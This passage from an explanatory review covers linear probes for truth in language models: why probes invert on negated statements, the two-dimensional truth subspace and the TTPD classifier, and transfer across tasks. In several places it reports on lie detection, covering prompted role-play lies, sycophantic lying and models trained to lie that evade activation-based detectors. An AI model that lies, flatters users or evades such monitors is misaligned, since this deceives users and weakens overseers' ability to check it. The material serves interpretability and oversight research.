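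The probes trained on text probability did clearly better than chance on some datasets but generally performed badly, especially on the negated statements and the number comparisons, where probability has almost no relation to truth. This control is somewhat less decisive than the negated statements because its training text differs from the test statements in more than one way. A probe trained on the last word of a half-finished product description might transfer poorly to sentences about cities for reasons unrelated to truth. Together, the two controls make probability an unlikely explanation for the transfer results, at least in the largest model.

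### Replication and newer models

The LessWrong replication covered a much wider range of data. It tested eight ways of finding a direction on 18 datasets and 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, a version of LLaMA-2 trained for conversation, for about 1,500 probes in total. It measured each probe's "recovered accuracy", which is its accuracy on a new dataset as a share of a reference accuracy for that dataset. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a mean-difference probe trained on a topic-classification dataset, averaged 92.8%.

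The 36% is more informative than the success of the best of so many probes, and it also means that nearly two thirds of the probes in those layers recovered 80% or less. The measure is also lenient. For most datasets it only requires the correct answer to a question to score higher than a wrong one, so it doesn't test whether a single cut-off between true and false works everywhere. Marks and Tegmark had the same difficulty, because their training data often didn't determine the best cut-off, and they left that problem to future work in the 2023 version.

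The results on LLaMA and LLaMA-2 date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since found linear separation in newer models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on several models. Logistic regression and the linear SVM were the most accurate, the mass-mean probe was reasonably accurate, and a small neural network was less accurate than either of the top two. The network can also fit nonlinear patterns, so its failure to beat them is some evidence that the encoding is linear. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

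*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It then tested them on 14 other datasets with conjunctions, disjunctions and facts from many fields. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the direction transferred best at layer 16, two layers later than for the simple templates. In Gemma-2-9B, the results of logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer, and only a method that models negation separately gave a stable result.

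A direction that separates true statements from false ones may misclassify statements that are neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a mean-difference probe in Llama-3-8B on statements about city locations, then added conformal prediction, which uses further labelled examples to find the range of scores in which the probe is reliable. The probe separated true and false statements well, but it also confidently classified statements without a truth value as true or false, when they should have fallen outside this range. A high score on a truth direction is therefore weak evidence of truth for a statement unlike those in the training data.

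Even for plain facts, a direction that separates true from false statements well in one dataset can fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. The same training data yielded a direction that worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

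## Negation and the two-dimensional truth subspace

If a probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, the activations must contain a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and negatively in negated ones. Experimenters found this failure in 2023, and in 2024 researchers at Heidelberg University and the Weizmann Institute explained it by replacing the single truth direction with a plane.

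### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training and got good results. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. Almost none of the statements contained a negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and added a seventh dataset about capitals. They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of ten probes.

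| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, with negations in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, with negations in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Five of the six results for probes trained without negations are worse than guessing. For the rows marked "with negations in training", Levinstein and Herrmann trained on all seven affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, and on the negated statements of the other topic. Even then accuracy never passed 63%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that goes along with truth in the training data and parts from it elsewhere. (They also doubt on conceptual grounds that a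 probe can measure what a model believes.)

CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a statement and its negation. It reached a low loss, but its accuracy was 50% to 57%. At the last layer, its output averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had centred the two groups to prevent this, as Burns and colleagues do. But these figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can also use differences in how the two groups spread around their average.

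The fault may also lie in the language model. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a range of benchmarks and found that the models were often insensitive to negation. If a model ignored "not", "Paris is not in France" would have nearly the same activation as "Paris is in France", and every probe trained on affirmative statements would label negated ones backwards. Adding negated statements to the training data would not help, because nearly identical activations would then carry opposite labels. The small gains in the table fit this explanation about as well as they fit Levinstein and Herrmann's. Deciding between them requires knowing whether a model's activations contain anything that keeps the same relation to truth when "not" appears.

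### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe each activation as a sum of three parts. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation of a statement from dataset i is then approximately

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ_i is the mean activation of dataset i. The cities statements and their negated versions count as two datasets, so μ_i accounts for both the topic and the presence of "not". The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, reverses under negation: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, and among negated statements the false ones do.

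Bürger and colleagues estimate the two vectors by least squares: they choose the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the actual activations and this formula. With equally many statements of all four kinds, the solution is simple. Take half the difference between the means of true and false statements, once for affirmative statements (call it d_A) and once for negated ones (d_N). According to the formula, d_A = t_G + t_P and d_N = t_G − t_P, so

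t_G = ½(d_A + d_N)

t_P = ½(d_A − d_N)

The general direction is therefore, up to its length, the mass-mean direction of a training set that contains both polarities in equal parts.

Two-dimensional activations are enough to show how a probe inverts. Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), with dataset means of zero.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
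| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained only on the affirmative statements gets the direction (1, 2), which is t_G + t_P. It separates its training data by a wide margin. On the negated statements it gives the true one −3 and the false one 3, an AUROC of 0. The same calculation works for any two vectors. The score of a true negated statement is

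(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

because the mixed terms cancel, even if the vectors are not perpendicular. In the example this is 1 − 4 = −3. The probe inverts whenever t_P is the longer vector, and it falls to chance when the two are equally long. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers, though with a smaller margin than on affirmative statements. With t_P = (0, 0.5), for instance, a true negated statement scores 0.75 and a true affirmative one 1.25.

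If we train on all four statements instead, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The t_P parts cancel, so the probe recovers t_G. A maximum-margin classifier also finds (1, 2) from the affirmative pair and (1, 0) from all four, so the inversion in this example doesn't depend on the type of probe.

The product τp is the truth value of a sentence with any "not" deleted. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences if we replace France with China. A direction that tracks τp could represent the truth of the unnegated claim, but it could equally represent the close association between "Paris" and "France" that Marks and Tegmark suspected in mid-sized models. If a model ignores "not", t_G is zero and only t_P remains.

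The formula also implies that, on pairs of a statement and its negation, the consistency requirement of CCS excludes t_P without any labels. After centring, an affirmative statement with truth value τ lies at τ(t_G + t_P), and its negation, which has the opposite truth value, lies at τ(t_P − t_G). A linear probe's two outputs always add up to 1 only if the constant b is zero and θᵀt_P = 0. The difference within a pair, 2τt_G, contains only the general direction. These results hold only as far as the formula does, since real activations contain other features that also flip within a pair.

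### Evidence for a plane

Bürger and colleagues assembled statements on six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, home countries of inventors and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had affirmative and negated statements, conjunctions with "and", disjunctions with "or", and German translations of a sample of the simple statements. Their main model was the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They recorded its activations at the final full stop in layer 12, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

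Both vectors, t_G and t_P, were estimated from five topics and tested on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. With all topics pooled, t_G reached an AUROC of 0.98. Logistic regression trained on affirmative and negated statements found a direction that separated true from false statements about as well as t_G, so on these data the special fitting procedure is not needed to find a direction that works for negated statements too. The result also rules out the explanation that this model ignores "not".

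The formula assumes two directions, so a good fit doesn't show that two are enough. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked for further dimensions. They centred each dataset and averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, and then ran PCA on the averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component accounted for about 60% of the variance. When they added negated statements, it took two components to account for slightly more than 60%. These two components had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P, respectively. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German sentences did not produce a third prominent component.

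More than a third of the truth-related variance lies outside the plane. Some of it is specific to single topics. After Bürger and colleagues projected the plane out of the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. When they added conjunctions to its training data, the probe generalized to conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so some of the structure outside the plane is shared across topics. They therefore describe the truth subspace as at least two-dimensional. The plane accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the original activations, before averaging.

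One could also describe this plane by the directions t_G + t_P, which separates true from false affirmative statements, and t_G − t_P, which does the same for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P because of their results on the number comparisons from *The Geometry of Truth*. True and false sentences of the form "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G and hardly at all along t_P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated. The training data contained no number comparisons, so this is good evidence that t_G is more than a mathematical average of two narrower directions.

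### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues turned these findings into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. They train it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, in four steps:

1. Estimate t_G by least squares.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements, and call its direction **p**.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its projections on t_G and on **p**.
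4. Train a second logistic regression on these two numbers to predict truth.

Unlike t_P, the direction **p** only indicates whether the sentence is negated. TTPD uses **p** to adjust the cut-off along t_G, because the best cut-off differs slightly between affirmative and negated sentences. The last step adds weighted projections onto t_G and **p**, so the classifier is still a linear probe with one direction, constrained to be a combination of the two.

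They compared TTPD with logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and CCS, all trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. To make the comparison fair, they gave the mass-mean probe a learned cut-off. The figures are accuracies with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Method | Unseen topics (%) | Lies and honest replies in scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
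| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

The three methods that use labels perform almost equally well on unseen topics. CCS scores about nine points lower than TTPD and varies much more between runs, even though it was trained on carefully matched pairs.

New sentence forms, such as conjunctions and disjunctions, were harder to classify. In the first version of the paper, Bürger and colleagues reported average accuracies on these of 75.1% for TTPD, 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for CCS, compared with about 50% for guessing. That version of TTPD also rescaled the projections by the length of the statement, a step they later dropped. On German statements, accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than on the English originals, which is evidence against a direction tied to English words such as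 "not". For number comparisons, TTPD reached 98% and 99% and logistic regression 90% and 92%, though logistic regression's accuracy varied widely between training runs.

The scenarios come from earlier work by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues. In one, the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. In a matching version, the house has no termites and the agent has no reason to lie. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B respond four times to each scenario in 26 such pairs, and one of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand. The accuracies in the table cover only the 49 clear lies and the 55 clearly honest replies. TTPD was right 59% of the time on the 18 lies he judged ambiguous.

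TTPD did much better than logistic regression in this test, mostly because it recognised more of the clear lies (91% against 57%). It beat the mass-mean probe by 3.3 points, or about three replies. A small gap is expected from the algebra, since a mass-mean probe trained on balanced polarities has nearly the same direction as t_G. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training on both polarities and using class means. The authors suggest that logistic regression does worse because it learns its direction and its cut-off together. The result also fits the LessWrong replication, where corrections fitted to one dataset transferred less well than a plain difference of means.

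A probe could do well in the scenarios by detecting the reason to lie instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked the cases in which the model had such a reason but answered honestly. TTPD classified 82% of these replies correctly and the mass-mean probe classified all of them correctly, but there were only six. The prompt also tells the model that the house has termites, so a lie contradicts the prompt. Success therefore shows that t_G responds to falsehood relative to the context, but is weaker evidence about how it responds to facts that the model has to recall.

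Later tests cast doubt on the use of such probes as general lie detectors. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 reasoning models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. *Did you lie*, an account of the study on LessWrong, reports that the median accuracy of the detectors that use activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The 94% figure from 2024 applies only to lies induced by a role-play prompt in one small model.

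TTPD's remaining errors often come from a misplaced cut-off. When cities were the test topic, t_G separated true and false statements perfectly, but the classifier still labelled about 200 false statements true because it had learned its cut-off from the other topics. In the scenarios, the AUROC along t_G was about 1.00, but accuracy was 94%. Logistic regression's AUROC there was only 0.86, so the direction itself had failed to transfer. t_G also failed to transfer to statements about inventors, where it did not properly separate "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S." (labelled true) from false statements of the same form.

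### How universal the plane is

The title *Truth is Universal* refers to a comparison across models. Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in the untuned LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B, which come from three companies and have 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, however, t_G alone separates true and false statements less well, and they note that a classifier that also used t_P could be much more accurate. They analysed only one layer of each model, generally the one with the clearest separation.

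In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. This model is a close successor to the one Bürger and colleagues used, and both have 32 layers.

| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G |
|---|---|---|
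| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than that of t_P |

At layer 12, the two shares add up to about 0.66, consistent with the "more than 60%" that Bürger and colleagues found there. But layer 12 is also where the two directions are equally strong. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

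These shares also account for the inverted probes. If t_G and t_P are roughly perpendicular, as the 2024 PCA results suggest, each one's share is proportional to its squared length, so we can substitute the shares into |t_G|² − |t_P|². At layer 7, this gives 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. The difference is about zero at layer 12 and positive by layer 16. The actual probes likewise inverted in the early layers and transferred well in the middle ones. The agreement is only approximate, since these were logistic-regression probes and the formula describes mass-mean probes. Still, the 2024 model explains the 2026 observations better than one might expect, given that the 2026 paper disputes the model's universality.

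Poulis and colleagues write that the early probes capture sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading. A probe that detected only "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that follows τp, the truth of the sentence without its "not". A natural reading is that the early layers represent whether Paris belongs with France, and the middle layers combine this with the negation. Nobody has confirmed this order by intervening on the two directions, which Bürger and colleagues named as future work.

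The replication across model families does not answer the objection about depth. If separation tends to be clearest at layers where both directions are strong, choosing the layer with the clearest separation will find a plane in one model after another. This criterion also doesn't pick out a single layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the layer with the best separation varies by task.

Levinstein and Herrmann's results are harder to reconcile with a transition. They probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the point where t_G should have become dominant, and their probes still did worse than chance on most of the negated statements. Their model, LLaMA 30b, was an older one, and linear probes failed in the same way on LLaMA-13B, from the same generation. Probes on LLaMA-2-70B, by contrast, often transferred from cities to negated cities without any negations in training. A plausible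 explanation is that t_G becomes dominant only in sufficiently capable models, but no one has measured the two shares layer by layer in LLaMA 30b. The final layers also prepare the next-token prediction, which may weaken whatever truth feature the middle layers had.

The claim that truth takes up two dimensions is therefore best restricted to a range of layers, which probably differs between models. The explanation of why probes fail on "not" does not require two dimensions at every layer. Wherever t_G and t_P are both present, a training set can separate them if and only if it contains both polarities. The later work also strengthens the case for a general direction, because it finds that t_G grows in the layers where t_P fades.

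It is less clear whether t_G is a single feature. Commenting on the Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether it might be a combination of several narrower features that line up on the statements tested so far. If so, a probe could fail on a new kind of text, just as probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The authors replied that they could not rule this out. They cited the transfer to new topics, sentence types and role-play lies, but agreed that tests on many more changes of data would be needed before anyone could be confident.

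## Whether one direction covers every kind of truth

The general direction t_G separates true from false in short factual statements and in lies told in role-play scenarios. Researchers have also tested truth probes on exam questions, arithmetic, summaries, fiction, moral judgments and flattery. Some report a universal truth direction, while others report a different one for each task. These conclusions look contradictory partly because "general" can refer to three different claims.

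### Three meanings of "general"

Suppose researchers have labelled data from n domains, where a domain may be a topic, a task or a kind of truth, and train one probe on each. A "general truth direction" can then mean any of the following:

1. *Pairwise transfer.* The probe trained on any one domain separates true from false in all the others.
2. *Joint separability.* Some single direction separates true from false in all n domains, whether or not training on one domain would find it.
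3. *Extrapolation.* A direction fitted to the n domains also works in a domain that contributed nothing to its training.

Pairwise transfer implies joint separability, because any of the n probes could serve as the common direction. The converse is false, as negation shows. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probes for affirmative and negated statements, (1, 2) and (1, −2), give inverted predictions on each other's data, yet (1, 0) separates true from false statements of both kinds. Joint separability doesn't imply extrapolation either, because finding the common direction may require labels from all n domains.

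Researchers test pairwise transfer by training a probe on one domain and testing it on the rest. They test joint separability by training on all the domains together and testing on new examples from the same domains. To test extrapolation, they have to leave a whole domain out, both when they train the probe and when they choose its layer and settings. Of the three, extrapolation is the one that matters for questions nobody can check, because they can't be labelled for training.

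### From one dataset to forty-one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data gives a more general direction. They collected 49 datasets from 17 tasks, including question answering, summarization and choosing the ending of a story, each with correct and incorrect answers. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and held out the eight datasets from the other three tasks to test how well the probes worked on new tasks. For comparison, they trained probes on TruthfulQA alone. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because probes on these were at least three points more accurate than probes on the residual stream. The table gives accuracies for Llama-2-7b-chat.

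| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression (%) | Mass-mean probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight datasets from three other tasks | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from 14 tasks | The same eight datasets | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| All 49 datasets | The same eight datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA failed almost completely when tested on other datasets. The pooled probes did much better on the same eight datasets, and they also beat the model's own judgments of whether an answer was correct (64.8%). The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

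This is evidence for a weak form of extrapolation. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training pool raised logistic regression's accuracy by another ten points. On one set of news summaries it rose from 64% to 90%, so much of what the probe used there was specific to the task. The mass-mean probe gained only one point, which fits the earlier finding that mean differences adapt less closely to their training data. Accuracy was higher in two other models, where the mass-mean probe reached 73.9% in Llama-2-13b-chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7b.

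A shared writing style could have helped the pooled probes. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, while the correct answers came with the data, so a direction that detects GPT-4's phrasing might carry over to new tasks. Style can't be the whole explanation, because some test datasets are multiple-choice and come with their own wrong options, and the mass-mean probe still reached 73% on one set of story endings and 71% on a set of questions about causes and effects.

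### Transfer in stronger models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues proposed that transfer depends mainly on how capable the language model is. For each of the six topics that Bürger and colleagues had used, they trained probes on its affirmative statements and tested them on its negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
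|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The criterion is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 is of little use, but the trend agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw across LLaMA-2 sizes. Bao and colleagues also showed that the structure comes from training. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes on one topic had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, every probe reached 1.0.

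Bao and colleagues concluded that weaker models have no consistent truth direction, but they tested only pairwise transfer, and a general direction can exist even when pairwise transfer fails. Probes on Llama-2-13B failed on two of the six topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in that model by training on both affirmative and negated statements. Testing only one layer of each model may also have caused some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the same kind of probe swapped true and false on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well in the middle layers.

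The same team found that probes trained on statements transfer surprisingly well to questions. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. One likely reason is that the model represents the simple facts but not the answers to many exam questions, so MMLU labels often don't match anything it represents, which makes them poor training data.

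They also applied a probe to the model's own answers to trivia questions. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. Only about 20% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, so the probe rejected few correct answers but accepted many incorrect ones.

### Detecting the model's own mistakes

The results least favourable to a single truth direction come from studies that test whether a probe can tell when the model's own answer is wrong, rather than classify statements written by an experimenter. A model that gives a wrong answer often has no better information, so the mistake may look just like a true statement in its activations. To spot such errors, a probe has to rely on other signs, such as how uncertain the model is or how hard the question was. These signs may differ between arithmetic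 and geography even if truth has a single representation.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, probing there instead of at the last generated token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

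A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76 and 0.72. There is no answer at that point, so the probe must be detecting something like the model's ability to answer the question. Another experiment also suggests that uncertainty is easier to detect than error. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained further probes to recognise patterns among them. The probes recognised questions that drew many different answers well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but recognised those on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer much less well (0.59 to 0.67).

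Uncertainty does not explain all of the results. Using a probe to choose among the 30 answers to the same question raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of question, especially those on which the model had no clear preference for the correct answer. The question's difficulty is the same for all 30 answers, so the probe must have detected something about the answers themselves. This supports the claim that activations hold information about truth that does not appear in the output.

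Orgad and colleagues took probes trained on one task, tested them on another, and compared each with a baseline that needs no probe: the model's lowest output score for any token of the answer. The transferred probes rarely beat this baseline. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness and no universal one.

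They measured transfer by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This score is never below 0.5, and an inverted probe with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as a success at 0.8, so values above 0.5 mean little in their results. Because the measure favours transfer, the poor comparison with the baseline is more convincing. The comparison shows that transferred probes are of little practical use for catching errors. It doesn't show where their remaining accuracy comes from, because a probe that only equals the baseline could still be reading a shared internal feature that also influences the output.

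Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also probed the correctness of the model's own answers. They used seven tasks, from general knowledge and biology to arithmetic, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge tasks but mostly failed to transfer between other pairs of tasks. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, but that description is too strong. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017, so a value of 0.3 would indicate a good deal of overlap.

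Their behavioural tests are stronger evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and accuracy dropped substantially for every choice of the seventh task. They then gave the probe more help. They allowed any weighted sum of the six existing directions,

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

and chose the weights α with labelled examples from the seventh task. The result was still worse than a probe trained freely on that task. A mixture of 16 small neural networks trained on the six tasks did no better than a linear probe. Extrapolation therefore failed in this setting, at a considerable practical cost. On an unseen task, ordinary probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average. A cautious calibration method reduced this to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% before.

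Differences in the data may explain part of the contrast with Liu and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues used six tasks rather than 14, and a model's own errors are harder to detect than planted ones. The choice of layers may also matter, because Azizian and colleagues probed the last layer and the layer three quarters of the way through the model, whereas truth directions for statements usually transfer best in the middle layers.

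### How separate directions can look like one

Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven tasks together, and it performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Joint separability therefore nearly holds in their data, despite the paper's title. Adding up the specialised probes' weights worked about as well as joint training.

This can happen without any shared truth feature. Suppose, for example, that domain 1 encodes truth only along the first axis, domain 2 only along the second, and domain 3 only along the third.

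| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0, 0) | Score along (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, domain 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, domain 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, domain 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| False, domain 2 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| True, domain 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, domain 3 | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe from domain 1 performs at chance in the other two domains. The sum of the three directions, (1, 1, 1), perfectly separates true from false statements in all three. But it does not extrapolate to a fourth domain with its own axis, where it gives every statement a score of 0.

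In real data, the sum has a cost, because it also adds up the noise from every axis. Let the noise along each axis be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The scores of a true and a false statement still differ by 2 on average, but for a sum of n directions this difference has a variance of 2ns², compared with 2s² for the specialised probe. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

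AUROC = Φ(√2 / (s√n))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With seven domains and s = 0.5, the AUROC falls from 0.998 for a specialised probe to 0.86 for the sum. With s = 0.25, it falls only from almost 1 to 0.98. So when the data is cleanly separated, it is hard to tell from accuracy whether a direction is shared across domains or is a sum of unrelated directions.

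The success of the summed weights is consistent both with orthogonal directions and with directions that share a component. Azizian and colleagues take it as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But they would interfere only if the overlap were negative. Adding directions that share a component reinforces it. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) add up to (2, 0), which is the general direction in the negation example. Azizian and colleagues' failure to reach the seventh task from the other six favours separate directions, at least for detecting errors.

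### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the positive and negative findings. They propose that a model has some truth directions common to all domains, some shared by a few and some specific to one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five types of truth and two types of lying.

| Domain | Example or set-up |
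|---|---|
| Definitional truth | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical truth | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical truth | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional truth | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical truth | "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", in reply to a described action |
| Sycophantic lying | The model gives up its own answer to agree with a user |
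| Expectation-inverted lying | A statement that follows a request to pretend to be dishonest |

The first five types make up a collection called FLEED. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for every type except the ethical one, about 1,200 per type, and Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical claims come from an existing dataset.

To produce sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with an invented biography, in which the user claimed, for example, a doctorate in mathematics and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the reply as a lie. The matching honest case used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was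 confident. The label therefore depends on whether the model changed its original answer, which may have been wrong.

In the expectation-inverted data, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

Within each domain, probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five FLEED types also transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitional truth, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical truth. The FLEED probes transferred to some of the three benchmarks in which the model lies in its own words, whether about insider trading, about its abilities or while playing a role. But they scored only about 0.55 on both new kinds of lying, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on FLEED. Probes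 therefore don't transfer between every pair of domains. The domains are still jointly separable, because a probe trained on all of them together performed about as well on each as the best individual probe.

Probes may transfer among the FLEED types partly by detecting negation. In four of the types, the true claims are the originals and the false ones are rewrites, some of which just add "not", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". A probe that partly detects negation would do well on all four. Detecting negation would not help on the ethical items, where "This is not wrong" may be true or false depending on the action, but transfer was good there too.

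The labels are reversed for expectation-inverted lying, so a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would have an AUROC near 0. The FLEED probes' AUROC of 0.55 means that the request to pretend changes the activations enough to disrupt the probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites the study as one of several in which probes inverted when something correlated with the label reversed.

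The reversed labels also mean that the pooled direction cannot be a direction for literal truth. To do well on all the domains, it must give true statements high scores in FLEED and low scores after the request to pretend. It might instead track whether the model does what the user expects, or combine different signals for different domains.

### Comparing probes by their scores

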